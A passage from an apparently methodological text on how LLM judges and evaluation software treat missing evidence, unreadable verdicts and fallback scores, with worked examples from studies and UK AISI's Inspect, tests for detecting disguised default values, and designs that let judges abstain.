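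A calculation shows how much the treatment of silence can matter here. One of Lin's scoring methods multiplies each possible score by the probability that the model assigns to it. If a model had no evidence on any symptom and spread its probability evenly over the four scores, the total would be

$$8\times\frac{0+1+2+3}{4}=12.$$

An interview that never mentioned symptoms would then count as a positive screen for depression. If the model followed the instruction to treat undiscussed symptoms as absent, the total would be 0.

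Lin did not measure how often models record absent evidence as a neutral score. Raters that ranked participants reasonably well still flagged people with few or no symptoms 35% of the time on average, which would fit scores drifting towards the middle when evidence is missing. But people who talked more were flagged more often than their questionnaire answers predicted, which counts against this explanation because longer interviews should leave fewer symptoms undiscussed.

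Recording 0 for undiscussed symptoms is correct if the goal is to record which symptoms a person reported. It is risky if a clinic wants to know who needs help, because a patient may sleep badly without mentioning it. The rule also affects who gets flagged. When Lin had every rater select the same number of people, switching to a prompt with this rule still changed the decision for 14% of participants.

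### Texts that lose their evidence

An experimenter can also remove evidence from a text and compare the scores. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a hiring study, the model MiniMax-M3 scored each version of a software engineer's résumé 20 times on a scale from 0 to 100. The original averaged 72.0. Removing three required qualifications lowered the average to 59.5, and adding three preferred qualifications to the original raised it to 81.2.

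The drop has two possible explanations. The model may have treated the omission as a sign that the applicant lacked the qualifications, which is reasonable for a résumé because applicants have good reason to list them. Or it may have moved the score towards the middle of the scale because it had less evidence. Removing qualifications from a résumé that starts below 50 could distinguish the two, because the score should rise if missing evidence pulls scores towards the middle.

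Evidence can also disappear by accident. Laya, a small model that chooses from a list of options without writing any text, reads at most 512 tokens, and the rest is cut off. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, tested its answers when the relevant passage is missing. They gave it documents containing only neutral office notices and asked five questions, such as which of twelve topics the document belonged to.

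Depending on the question, Laya's most common answer made up 71% to 98% of its answers. On the topic question, it chose one topic for 74% of the documents, and only 3% of its answers matched the topic of the missing passage. Khan and T also tested two versions of Laya with additional training, and each had a different most common answer. An analyst who knows one version's most common answer therefore can't assume that it will stay the same after an update.

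Laya's confidence did not reveal the problem, averaging 0.57 whether the relevant passage was within its reading limit or beyond it. A pipeline that kept only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 would accept 15% of the answers based on the passage and 17% of those given without it. Laya is much simpler than the chat models in the other experiments, and the documents were artificial, so these percentages are weak evidence about larger models. But any pipeline that cuts off long texts can remove the relevant passage before the model reads it, and the person who wrote the codebook may never notice.

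## Scores that software writes when the judge fails

In most of the tests so far, the models returned a label or a number. In a large annotation run, some calls to the judge produce neither, and the software then has to stop, try again, skip the item, or write a value of its own.

### How a score fails

Suppose a pipeline uses a judge to rate, from 1 to 5, how fair a customer considers a restaurant's prices. The judge has to return the rating in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read.

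The request itself may fail because the provider's server is overloaded, the connection drops, or the reply takes longer than the pipeline allows. The pipeline then has no text to read.

The judge may also reply without giving a rating. It may refuse because the review is full of insults, or it may reach its token limit first. *SLMJury* gave judges only 10 tokens for a quick verdict. Three of the 16 models always write out their reasoning first and would have run out of tokens before reaching a verdict, so the study tested them only with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

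Sometimes the parser can't read the rating in the reply, for instance because the judge left out a closing bracket. Other times it reads a value that the scale doesn't allow, such as a 7. According to the documentation of a grading tool for Drupal, a system for managing websites, an answer outside the tool's range of 0 to 1 is a sign that the judge used another scale. If the restaurant judge used a scale from 1 to 10, lowering its 7 to 5 would turn a fairly good rating into the best possible one.

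A retry helps when the cause of the failure is temporary. If each attempt fails independently 10% of the time, one retry leaves 1% of items without a score. By default, SAP's *agent_inspect.metrics.scorer package*, a tool for testing AI agents, allows up to five retries. Retrying helps less if the judge always picks the most probable next token, because the same prompt will usually produce the same unreadable reply.

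When retries run out, the result depends on how the software handles the missing scores. Suppose the judge has scored eight of ten reviews, with a mean of 4. The mean stays at 4.0 if the software leaves out the other two, but falls to 3.8 if it records them as 3 and to 3.2 if it records them as 0, which isn't on the scale.

### Filling in 0.5 to avoid selection bias

In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had LLMs rate machine translations into African languages and compared the results with human ratings. In the few cases where an LLM's reply was uninterpretable, they recorded a neutral 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that discarding these replies could introduce selection bias, hide a model's weaknesses and make systems harder to compare.

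Dropping the cases where a judge fails can cause selection bias. Suppose two judges decide whether 1,000 translations are acceptable, and both are right on 90% of the 800 easy ones. The first judge also answers the 200 hard ones and gets half of them right, for an overall accuracy of 82%. The second returns gibberish for every hard translation. If the analyst drops those cases, the second judge's accuracy is 90%, so it looks better than the first because it failed on the hard translations. Failures could well cluster on hard cases like this. GPT-4o, which Li and colleagues also tried as a translator, declined to translate into Ewe and Wolof more than half the time.

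A rating of 0.5 describes how much of the meaning a translation preserves. Li and colleagues' prompt defines 34 out of 100 as preserving some of the meaning and 67 as preserving most of it, so 0.5 is about halfway between the two. This is different from giving the judge half credit. Half credit for the hard translations would bring the second judge back to 82%.

Li and colleagues measure a judge's quality by how strongly its ratings correlate with the human ones. If failures are random, the formulas for the covariance and variance of a filled column give the correlation after filling:

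$$r^* = r\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1+p\,(s-m)^2/v}}.$$

Here *r* is the correlation without failures, *p* the share of failures, *s* and *v* the mean and variance of the judge's real ratings, and *m* the filled value of 0.5. Two judges could each have a correlation of 0.60 without failures and fail on 5% of items. If the first judge's ratings average 0.5, its correlation drops to 0.58. If the second judge's ratings average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.15, its correlation drops to 0.53. Filling in 0.5 therefore makes these two equally good judges harder to compare.

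The loss is tiny if there were very few failures, but Li and colleagues don't report the number, and even a tiny loss could change the result of one of their comparisons. SSA-COMET had an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.626, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the LLMs, had 0.625. Li and colleagues sensibly describe the two as similar on this measure. The rule can only affect the LLMs, because SSA-COMET always outputs a number.

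They also don't apply their own argument consistently. In one variant, the LLMs had to mark translation errors before rating, and two models' output collapsed on one language pair each. Each model's average leaves out the pair it collapsed on. Gemini 2.0 Flash collapsed on English to Twi and had an average correlation of 0.508 on the other nine pairs, ahead of Llama 4 400B with 0.484 on all ten. If the collapse counted as zero, Gemini 2.0 Flash would average 0.457 and fall behind. On the nine pairs that both models completed, it leads by 0.508 to 0.477.

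Comparing judges only on items they all rated, and reporting each judge's failure rate next to the result, would remove the second judge's unfair advantage in the example above. Neither this comparison nor the default scores of 0.5 would show how well that judge handles hard translations.

### Recording a tie after one retry

In *LaoBench*, Gao, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested language models in Lao. For 500 open-ended prompts, LLM judges compared each model's answer with one by GPT-5-High and gave a verdict of A, B or tie. If a judge's reply was not valid JSON or gave any other verdict, the software asked once more. If the second reply was also invalid, the software recorded a tie, which counts as half a win, "to avoid introducing systematic bias".

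Recording a failed comparison as a tie favours neither answer in that comparison, but over many comparisons it pulls each model's win rate towards 50%. This helps models that usually lose and hurts models that usually win. As with any filled-in value, recording ties produces a smaller error than deleting failed comparisons only if the missing results would have averaged closer to 50% than to the observed win rate.

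Recording failed comparisons as ties instead of leaving them out makes little difference for the models that Gao and colleagues tested. Win rates ranged from 44.6% to 54.2%, depending on the model and the judge. Even if 5% of the comparisons had failed, the two methods would have given win rates within 0.3 percentage points of each other. The 95% confidence intervals extend roughly two to three points in each direction.

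The choice matters more for a weak model. Suppose it wins 10% of the comparisons that the judge completes, and the judge fails on 5% of all comparisons. Deletion then reports 10%, and recording ties reports 12%. Which is closer to the truth depends on the reason for the failures:

- The judge may fail when the model's answer is gibberish, which would have lost anyway. The true win rate is then 9.5%, and deletion gives the smaller error.
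- The judge may fail when the two answers are equally good, because it discusses their merits instead of naming a winner. The true rate is then about 12%, and recording ties is correct.

A researcher could read a few dozen of the failed replies to find out which is more common.

The ties are also hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues told the judges to declare a tie when both answers were similarly good or similarly bad, so a recorded tie can mean either of those or that the judge's reply was unreadable. The judges also saw each pair in both orders, and the software averaged the two results. A win in one order and an unreadable reply in the other gives 0.75, the same as a win and a genuine tie.

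### Whose output failed

Gao and colleagues use a stricter rule for the models they test, counting an unreadable answer to a multiple-choice question as wrong. This is reasonable because a model that ignores the instruction to pick one of four options has failed at part of its task. An unreadable reply from the judge, however, provides no information about the tested model.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, makes the same distinction in its evaluation software, Inspect. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, an answer that is not in the required format counts as incorrect. If Inspect can't read an LLM judge's verdict, it marks the sample (one question or task in the test) as unscored. It stores the value NaN ("not a number") and keeps the judge's reply as an explanation. Inspect leaves unscored samples out of the average and reports how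 many there were.

The distinction is harder to apply when the judges themselves are being tested, as in *SLMJury*. When judges decide whether an answer is correct, *SLMJury* counts a missing verdict as wrong and reports the share of verdicts that were readable. With the longer token limit, Qwen3-0.6B gave a readable verdict on 95.3% of items. It was right on 76.4% of all items and 80.1% of the items it decided. For ratings from 1 to 5, no single value would be wrong for every item, and the study drops unreadable ratings but counts how many there are.

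| Source | Output that failed | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Rating by an LLM under test | Records 0.5 |
| Gao and colleagues | Verdict by a judge | Retries once, then records a tie |
| Gao and colleagues | Multiple-choice answer by a model under test | Counts it as wrong |
| *SLMJury* | Correct-or-incorrect verdict by a judge under test | Counts it as wrong |
| *SLMJury* | Rating by a judge under test | Leaves it out and counts the failure |
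| UK AISI | Verdict by a judge | Leaves it out and counts the failure |
| UK AISI | Answer by a model under test | Counts it as 0 |

Only Li and colleagues record a neutral value when the system under test fails. Their rule seems unlikely to reveal a model's weaknesses, since a score of 0.5 can happen to be close to the human rating.

Software can also record its own failure to read an answer as an error in the answer. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, a reference page for programmers, Inspect's scorer for mathematics limits how long it spends reading an answer and marks the answer incorrect if it runs out of time. The time needed depends on how busy the computer is, so the same answer could be scored correct on an idle machine and incorrect on a busy one.

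### Four samples and two averages

UK AISI illustrates the policy with a test of four samples. The model answers the first correctly and the second incorrectly. The scoring code crashes on the third, and the judge's verdict on the fourth is unreadable. Only the first two count, so the accuracy is 1/2. Inspect reports two scored samples and one unscored sample, and it records the crash separately as an error. By default, Inspect stops at the first error, so the user must change that setting for the run to continue past the crash.

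The accuracy can differ if the third sample crashes earlier, while the tested model is still working on it. The `score_on_error` setting makes Inspect score whatever the model has produced by then. If that partial work is incorrect, it counts in the average and the accuracy falls to 1/3. The lower accuracy is fair if the model caused the crash, but harsh if a server went down.

Filling both gaps in the original example with 0.5 would give an accuracy of 0.5, the same as leaving them out, but only because the two scored samples average 0.5. If the model had answered both of those correctly, leaving out the gaps would give 1 and filling them would give 0.75. In the original example, with one correct and one incorrect answer, the true accuracy on all four samples could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

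Inspect can also rerun a sample after an error, but it repeats the whole sample, including the tested model's work. If the judge's server fails, the second attempt may grade a different answer. If the judge times out more often on long answers, reruns would replace some of them with shorter ones, and the scored answers would be shorter on average than those the model usually writes. An unreadable verdict doesn't trigger a rerun.

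The count of unscored samples can miss failures when a test runs each sample more than once. If a sample runs twice and one verdict is "correct" but the other is unreadable, the sample's default average is 1.0 and it counts as scored. A test that runs 100 samples twice could lose 100 of its 200 verdicts this way and still report no unscored samples.

Inspect has a separate way to handle questions that don't apply. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, a guide for people who write their own scoring code, recommends returning no score when a sample is outside a scorer's scope, such as an essay question for a scorer that tests computer code. These samples don't add to the unscored count. Inspect doesn't do this by default when a judge finds no evidence. If the judge replies "cannot determine" and the expected grades don't include that answer, the guide's example code finds no grade and records `grader_failed`,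 the same reason it gives for gibberish. The judge's full reply stays in the log, so a person can still tell the two apart.

### How labels turn into zeros

Inspect's standard scorers use four letters, which the software later converts to numbers:

| Label | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| C | Correct | 1.0 |
| P | Partially correct | 0.5 |
| I | Incorrect | 0.0 |
| N | No answer | 0.0 |

N is for samples where the model produced nothing to grade, such as an empty reply or a refusal that the scorer detected. Before Inspect computes the accuracy, it combines the runs of each sample in a step called a reducer. The simplified code in UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* shows that the default reducer converts every label to a number and then takes the mean, even if there is only one run. N and I both become 0.0, so they count the same in the accuracy calculation.

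A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and refuses the other 30 therefore gets the same 0.70 as one that answers everything and makes 30 mistakes. That score is fine for measuring how often a model gives a correct answer, but misleading for measuring how often it gives a wrong one. Similarly, an average of 0.5 can mean one partially correct run or one correct and one incorrect run.

The original labels remain in the records of individual runs. In August 2026, UK AISI added a separate field for the reason behind an unusual score, with standard values such as `refusal`, `no_response` and `grader_failed`. If a sample's runs have different reasons, the reducer may discard them, but an analyst who needs them can find them in the individual runs.

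The conversion can also turn correct answers into zeros. Besides the four letters, the converter recognises numbers and common words such as "yes", "no", "true" and "false". It converts any other string, including "pass", to 0.0. If a scorer labels 80 of 100 answers "pass" and the other 20 "fail", both words become 0.0, and Inspect reports an accuracy of 0% instead of 80%.

Defining "pass" as correct in the accuracy calculation doesn't fix this, because the reducer has already replaced the words with zeros. UK AISI therefore shows programmers how to use the same definition in both steps.

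An accuracy of 0% will probably make someone check the code. A smaller error is easier to miss. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, but the scorer writes "C" for 72 of them and "pass" for the other 8, the reported accuracy is 72% instead of 80%, which looks like an ordinary result.

Inspect has safer defaults when one part of a multi-part score is missing. Its standard calculations leave out the missing part and count it as unscored, according to UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers*. A separate function for averaging a single part stops with an error unless the user tells it to skip missing values or count them as 0.

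### Rules that change between versions

The same test can produce different results after a software update. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), which lists the changes in each version of Inspect, contains several new rules for failed scores from August and September 2026:

- A judge sometimes wrote "GRADE: CI", which combines the letters for correct and incorrect. Inspect used to score the answer as correct and now leaves it unscored.
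- When a judge's final grade was a letter that its instructions didn't offer, Inspect used to take a grade that the judge had mentioned earlier in its reasoning. It now leaves these samples unscored too.
- Inspect used to mark a multiple-choice answer as incorrect if the model put the letter in bold or wrote it as a formula. It now recognises these formats.
- If a multiple-choice question had no options because of a mistake in the dataset, Inspect used to mark the model's answer as incorrect. It now raises an error.

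The rule for panels of judges changed as well. The most common grade used to win, and the order of the judges decided ties. Now a grade needs votes from more than half of the whole panel, and UK AISI specifies that an unreadable verdict doesn't lower this threshold. With three judges, two votes for "correct" and one unreadable reply still produce a score, but one vote for "correct" and two unreadable replies leave the sample unscored. Under the old rule, that single vote could have decided the grade.

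Some faulty fallbacks were perfect scores rather than zeros or midpoints. Until October 2026, two of Inspect's scorers gave one when removing formatting left the reference answer empty. UK AISI warns that rescoring old results under the August rule for unexpected letters may change the averages and the number of scored samples. Anyone comparing a model's results from July and November 2026 should therefore rescore both with the same version of Inspect before concluding that the model has changed.

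## Recognising default values in a dataset

When the logs are gone, the pattern of the scores may still show where default values are likely. Suppose a judge has rated 1,000 restaurant reviews from 1 to 5 on how fair the customer finds the prices, and half of the scores are 3s. Many customers may have found the prices average, the judge may avoid 1s and 5s, or it may have given 3s to reviews that never mention prices.

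Database researchers call a missing value that looks like a real one a disguised missing value. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) traces such values to mandatory fields for which people have no true answer, fake answers given to protect privacy, and guesses. A required score is like a mandatory field for an LLM judge. According to the catalogue, disguised missing values can be impossible to detect when an attribute contains only a few and they fit the overall distribution.

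### Values that look normal

Some disguised values are easy to find because they are absurd, such as a blood pressure of 0. Hua and Pei (2007), in *Cleaning Disguised Missing Data*, studied disguised values that look ordinary. For example, a web form may preselect "male", and many customers may leave it that way because they don't want to answer. If an analyst knows that about half of the customers are men, a large surplus of men in the data reveals the problem. This check doesn't work for an LLM's scores of restaurant reviews, because nobody knows in advance what share should get a 3.

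Hua and Pei look for default values by checking the other columns. If "male" is the default and customers skip the gender question at random, the rows marked "male" contain the real men plus a random sample of everyone else. In the restaurant dataset, suppose that each customer also gave an overall star rating. Customers who really gave prices a 3 should rarely give one or five stars overall. If the software recorded a 3 after random timeouts, the overall ratings alongside those 3s would be as mixed as in the whole dataset.

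To measure the resemblance, Hua and Pei compare how strongly pairs of values go together in the suspicious rows and in the whole table:

$$\text{lift}(a,b)=\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

If 10% of reviews give one star, 20% are about pizzerias and 4% are both, the lift is 0.04/(0.1 × 0.2) = 2, so the two occur together twice as often as they would by chance. For each value, the method looks for a large group of rows containing it whose lifts match those of the whole table. It found disguised missing values in a diabetes dataset that many machine learning studies had treated as complete.

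The method can mistake correct values for defaults. Many people file their tax returns on the last day, so the returns with that date resemble a random sample even though the date is correct. The method can also miss defaults that don't occur at random. If customers who loved the food tend not to mention prices, the reviews that don't mention them will have more stars than average and won't resemble the whole dataset. The method is therefore better suited to defaults caused by random software failures than to those caused by a lack of evidence in the text.

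### Judges that avoid the ends of the scale

A judge can also give too many middling scores when it has all the evidence. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with drawings from a screening test for cognitive impairment. Patients draw a clock that shows ten past eleven, and a rater scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The study used 597 drawings that people had already scored, with 100 at each level from 1 to 5 and 97 at 0. The mix of drawings therefore could not explain a surplus of middling scores.

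GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 unrecognisable drawings. It gave a 4 to 60 of the 100 accurate ones and a 5 to only 22. The same pattern was stronger in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave a 5 to just three accurate drawings, and in Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-5 also made these errors on a separate set of 386 drawings from Thailand.

Zhang and colleagues tested two explanations for GPT-5's scoring errors. The prompt may have given too little information about what each score looks like, so they added 30 scored examples, five for each level. Accuracy on the best drawings rose from 22% to 52%, but on the worst ones it rose only from 35% to 41%. Medical language may also have made its scoring cautious, but when they tried a prompt without it, accuracy on the best drawings fell to 5%.

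Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because a judge can only err upwards on a 0 and downwards on a 5. An image model that Zhang and colleagues trained on such drawings moved 25.6% of the drawings towards the centre, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. GPT-5 also made more errors overall, which may explain part of the difference.

Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 could recognise top drawings but was reluctant to give top scores, because it gave 26 drawings a 5 when their correct score was 4. However, it gave fewer 5s to the drawings that deserved them, so it may have been unable to tell the two levels apart.

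The distribution of misplaced scores is the most useful detail for someone inspecting a dataset. GPT-5's misplaced scores were mostly off by one step, which made 1s and 4s too common, and its errors on drawings that deserved a 2 or 3 were smaller and more balanced. A default value would instead create a peak at a single score. The two patterns look the same on a three-point scale, because one step from either end leads to the middle.

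### Peaks near the top

Default values need not be in the middle of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, twelve judges rated a preferred and a rejected chatbot response to each of 5,000 prompts, seeing each response on its own. On a scale of 1 to 10, the preferred responses often averaged above 8, but some judges gave the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8.

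These high scores produced many ties. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama3 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it gave both responses the same score in 42.5%. InternLM2.5 20B tied 69.0% of pairs. On a ten-point scale, Llama3 still tied 27.1% and InternLM2.5 33.8%.

The researchers think that judges give high scores because most responses look good when there is nothing to compare them with. The high scores may also be partly right, because a rejected response is only worse than the other one and could still deserve a 7. A peak at 8 therefore does not prove that a dataset contains default values, but an analyst who checks only for too many 5s could miss defaults at 8 or at the bottom of the scale, such as the 1s that Gemini 3.8 Flash gave to applicants whose notes listed only hobbies.

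### Gaps and constant scores in a dental coaching test

Default values are easier to spot before anyone has filled in the missing scores. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) used five judges to score 1,200 responses from AI coaches for dental hygiene students. The judges scored each response on seven criteria, such as correctness, relevance and safety, so each judge should have produced 8,400 scores.

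Gemma-4-31B-it had the most gaps, with 137 missing scores (1.6%). These were spread across 125 responses, so an analyst who dropped every response with a missing score would lose 10.4% of them. Of the gaps, 107 were in correctness and completeness, the two criteria for which the judge also receives a reference answer. The reference answer makes the prompt longer, which may explain the clustering, since Gemma's gaps were more common in longer prompts. Qwen3.8-27B lacked 54 scores, 25 of them for instruction following. DeShong and colleagues reran the missing items on the three judges they hosted themselves and got the same gaps.

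They left the gaps empty. Suppose the software had instead recorded 0.5, the middle of the scale from 0 to 1. For correctness, Gemma lacked 57 scores and otherwise averaged about 0.93, so its average would have fallen by

$$\frac{57}{1200}\times(0.93-0.5)\approx 0.02.$$

This is more than the 0.016 that separated the two best-trained coaches under this judge, so an uneven split of the missing scores between them could have changed which one came out ahead. The problem would be hard to spot from the scores alone, because Gemma gave about 190 responses less than 1.0 for correctness, and another 57 scores of 0.5 would look like mediocre answers. But an analyst who compared criteria and prompt lengths could notice that the 0.5s clustered in the same places as the missing scores.

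*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a method for combining the scores of several judges, excludes any model with more than 10% missing or out-of-range outputs on a dataset. Gemma would easily pass this check in the dental test. Any judge would pass it if the software had first replaced its missing outputs with valid scores.

DeShong and colleagues also looked for constant scores within six groups of 200 responses, one group for each version of the coaches. GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response in four groups a perfect score for instruction following. Granite-4.2-30B did the same for relevance in two groups and for safety in one.

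A constant score can be correct, since all 200 responses may have followed the instructions. One way to check is to look at how the judge scores clearly bad responses. In this test, 35 responses had hit the length limit, and nearly all ended in repeated, unrelated or invented text. GPT-6.1 Sol's average score for instruction following was 0.71 for these responses and 0.99 for the others from the same two groups, so it does give bad responses lower scores. Granite-4.2-30B's average score for relevance was 0.98 for the bad responses and 0.99 for the others, while the other four judges scored the bad responses 0.37 to 0.55 points lower than the rest. A perfect relevance score from Granite is therefore weak evidence that a response is relevant.

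### An overused fallback category

When judges assign categories instead of numbers, the default may be a fallback such as "other" or "neutral". Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, studied a codebook for statements about the results of European Union summits. A statement can claim credit, share credit, shift blame or be "Descriptive", meaning it does none of these. Llama-3.3-70B labelled 70 of 172 statements Descriptive, but human coders had given 29 of those 70 a different label.

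Tai and Li read some of the misclassified statements and found that the codebook contradicted itself. One rule classified statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as Descriptive, while another allowed them to count as giving credit. They rewrote the first rule so that such statements count as Descriptive only if they credit no specific actor.

They then tested both versions on 321 new statements. Their published figures imply that the number of Descriptive labels fell from about 115 to 95. Llama correctly labelled 64 of the 100 statements that shared credit, up from 53, but only 59 of the 100 Descriptive statements, down from 67.

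The new rule did not bring the same gains with another model, Gemma-4-31B. A different revision written to fix Gemma's errors improved Gemma's labels for shared credit but made Llama's worse. Tai and Li therefore recommend testing a revision on the model that will do the annotation.

The number of fallback labels can look right even when many of the labels are wrong. In a second test, Llama sorted 573 news reports about political violence in Pakistan into twelve categories. Human coders had put 50 of them under "Other", and Llama used that label about 54 times, but only 21 reports got the label from both. Llama classified 15 of the coders' 50 "Other" reports as assassinations, partly because the codebook didn't require evidence that someone had targeted the victim.

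The human labels can be wrong too. Tai and Li found that nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had two different labels. They therefore read five to ten examples of each common error before deciding whether the model, the codebook or the human labels caused it.

### Testing a suspicious peak

The table applies five tests to the restaurant dataset, in which 500 of 1,000 reviews got a 3 for prices. The results are invented.

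| Test | Result | What it suggests | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare 3s by criterion and length | Food 15%, prices 50%. For prices: short reviews 70%, long ones 30% | Many short reviews may not mention prices | Whether customers who write little find prices average |
| Count constant columns | Every review has a 3 for parking | The judge may never have found evidence about parking | Whether parking really was average everywhere |
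| Remove the passage about prices | 85 of 100 reviews now get a 3 | The judge usually gives a 3 without evidence | How many of the original 3s are defaults |
| Ask for a supporting quotation | 180 of the 500 3s have a relevant one | The other 320 may have no support | Whether the quotation led to the score |
| Ask what each 3 meant | 290 answers of "no evidence" | Many 3s are probably defaults | How the judge actually chose the score |

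Comparing scores across criteria and text lengths requires only the dataset and the length of each text. If long reviews have more 3s than short ones, the analyst should check whether the pipeline cuts off long texts or the judge fails on long prompts. The comparison should include every score, because the default could also be a 1 or a 4.

Counting constant columns takes just as little effort, but the analyst should also do it separately for each judge and each source of texts. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores for instruction following were constant in four groups of dental responses and varied in the other two, so a check of the whole column would have missed the four constant groups.

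**Removing the relevant passage** shows what the judge does without evidence. Wang and Song recommend including texts with little or no evidence in any validation set. The analyst picks 100 reviews that clearly discuss prices and did not get a 3, deletes the sentences about prices and has the judge score the reviews again. The analyst also makes a second version of each original review, deleting an equally long passage about something else. If these versions also get many 3s, the cause may be the damaged text rather than the missing evidence.

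This test reveals the judge's default but not the software's. A programmer can find the software's default by giving the parser an unreadable reply and checking what value appears in the dataset.

Individual scores can be checked by asking the model to quote the evidence for them. In *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), a model predicted fans' ratings of their overall experience from their comments, and also reported its confidence and a short summary of the strongest evidence. An exact quotation is easier to verify than a summary because software can search the review for it. A person still has to check that the quotation is relevant, since a model might quote "huge portions" as evidence about prices. The request should go in a separate call, because adding it to the original prompt could change the scores.

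**Asking the judge what each 3 meant** follows the British survey in which people explained their "neither/nor" answers. The judge can choose between mixed prices, average prices and no evidence. It should also answer the same question about some 2s and 4s. If it often answers "no evidence" for those too, either the question is leading or the defaults are not limited to 3s.

The last two tests are more useful together. Suppose 280 of the 500 scores of 3 have no relevant quotation and an answer of "no evidence", while 170 have a relevant quotation and an answer of "mixed" or "average". The two tests disagree about the other 50, and a person can read those reviews. If the tests are right wherever they agree, between 280 and 330 of the scores are defaults.

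Changing the scale gives limited evidence of whether a peak at the midpoint reflects real neutral findings or defaults. Both could move the peak from 3 on a scale of 1 to 5 to 5 on a scale of 0 to 10. Small changes in the peak are also weak evidence, because a new scale alone can shift the scores, as in the study by Jo and colleagues. But a second scale can help with qualities such as toxicity. If most texts that score 0 on a scale of −5 to 5 also score 0 on a scale of 0 to 10, the 0 probably means "not toxic" on both scales.

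### Estimating the number of defaults

Survey statisticians have developed models for inflated middle categories. *A Mixture Model for Middle Category Inflation in Ordered Survey Responses* (Bagozzi and Mukherjee, 2012) treats middle answers as a mixture of real middle opinions and answers from uninformed people who want to save face. *A Rating Scale Mixture Model to Account for the Tendency to Middle* (Colombi, Giordano and Tutz, 2021) also allows for a tendency to choose extreme answers, which could make it useful for judges whose scores cluster near the top.

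The basic idea fits in one equation. Let π be the share of defaults in the whole dataset, all of them 3s, and let *q* be the share of 3s among the real scores. The total share of 3s is then

$$P(3)=\pi+(1-\pi)\,q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{P(3)-q}{1-q}.$$

In the restaurant dataset, *P*(3) is 0.5. If 20% of the real scores are 3s, π is 0.375, which means 375 defaults. If 35% are 3s, there are about 231. The analyst can't determine *q* from the scores alone, so the estimate depends on what they assume about the real scores or can learn about them from other variables.

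Reading a random sample of the reviews scored 3 avoids this assumption. If a person reads 50 and finds that 30 never mention prices, an estimated 60% of the 3s are defaults, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

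## Giving the judge a way to abstain

A judge can report missing evidence only if the prompt allows an answer for it. The simplest design adds "NA" to the rating scale. Le Mens and Gallego (2023) used this design in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* to place tweets by members of the US Congress on a scale from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). Their prompt told the model to answer "NA" if a tweet had no political content. For party manifestos, they asked for each sentence's position on economic policy, with "NA" for sentences about anything else, and averaged the numeric scores. A sentence about prisons is therefore left out of the economic average instead of pulling it towards 50.

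The positions that the best models assigned correlated above 0.90 with measures based on expert coding, crowd workers or votes in Congress. But the models differed greatly in how often they gave a number. Of 899 tweets, GPT-4 Turbo scored 469, GPT-4o 557 and Llama 3.1 8B 893.

Le Mens and Gallego checked whether GPT-4o's missing scores were reasonable by using ratings from about 20 people per tweet, who could also answer "not applicable". Tweets that GPT-4o scored had 18.7 human position ratings on average, compared with 11.6 for those it left unscored. People also saw less political content in the unscored tweets, although more than half of the raters still gave these tweets a position. The form may have encouraged this, because its slider started in the centre and "not applicable" was a separate checkbox.

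A missing score can mean that the model judged the tweet unpolitical or that scoring failed. Llama 2 13B scored only 165 tweets, and these had fewer human position ratings (13.5) than the ones it left unscored (16.5). This contradicts Le Mens and Gallego's statement that, for every model, the scored tweets had more of these ratings. Many of Llama 2 13B's missing scores were probably failures.

### An output with two fields

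A separate status field keeps these cases apart. For the question of how fair a customer considers a restaurant's prices, the judge could fill in this form:

```
status:  "scored", "no_evidence" or "not_applicable"
score:   1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or null
```

Null means that the field is empty. The judge must give a number if the status is "scored" and null otherwise.

| Text | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
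| "The main courses were a bargain, but the wine was absurdly expensive." | scored | 3 |
| "Wonderful soup, and the waiter remembered our names." | no_evidence | null |
| A job advertisement for a chef that ended up among the reviews | not_applicable | null |

Only the first text enters the average. If the judge answers "no_evidence" and also gives a 3, the software should reject the reply and ask again, because either field could be wrong. When the retries run out, the software writes a fourth status, "failed", which the judge can't choose.

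The status should come before the score, because a model writes its answer from left to right and will then have to determine whether there is evidence before it produces a number. A pipeline can also split the two questions into separate calls and rate only the reviews that pass the first. This makes the first step easy to check against human answers, but every review with evidence needs an extra call, and a wrong "no" removes a usable review from the average.

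A third field could hold a quotation that supports the score, like those used to check suspicious 3s. Requiring a quotation works less well when the evidence is spread over a whole text, as with a sarcastic tone. A strict judge might then abstain because no single sentence is enough.

### Judges that may answer N/A

An N/A option helps only if the judge notices that something is missing. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested this with judges that see an image, a question about it and an answer, and rate the answer from 1 to 10. In one case, the answer added up numbers along a spiral in the image. When Lee and colleagues replaced the image with a black one, GPT-5.1 still gave the answer a 10, and its explanation referred to "the spiral in the image".

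They then let three judges answer N/A and measured how often each one did:

| Change to the input | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image missing | 9% | 16% | 5% |
| Question missing | 52% | 51% | 4% |
| Both missing | 87% | 96% | 20% |
| Unrelated question | 0% | 23% | 19% |
| Unrelated image | 4% | 45% | 9% |
| Harmless changes | 0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

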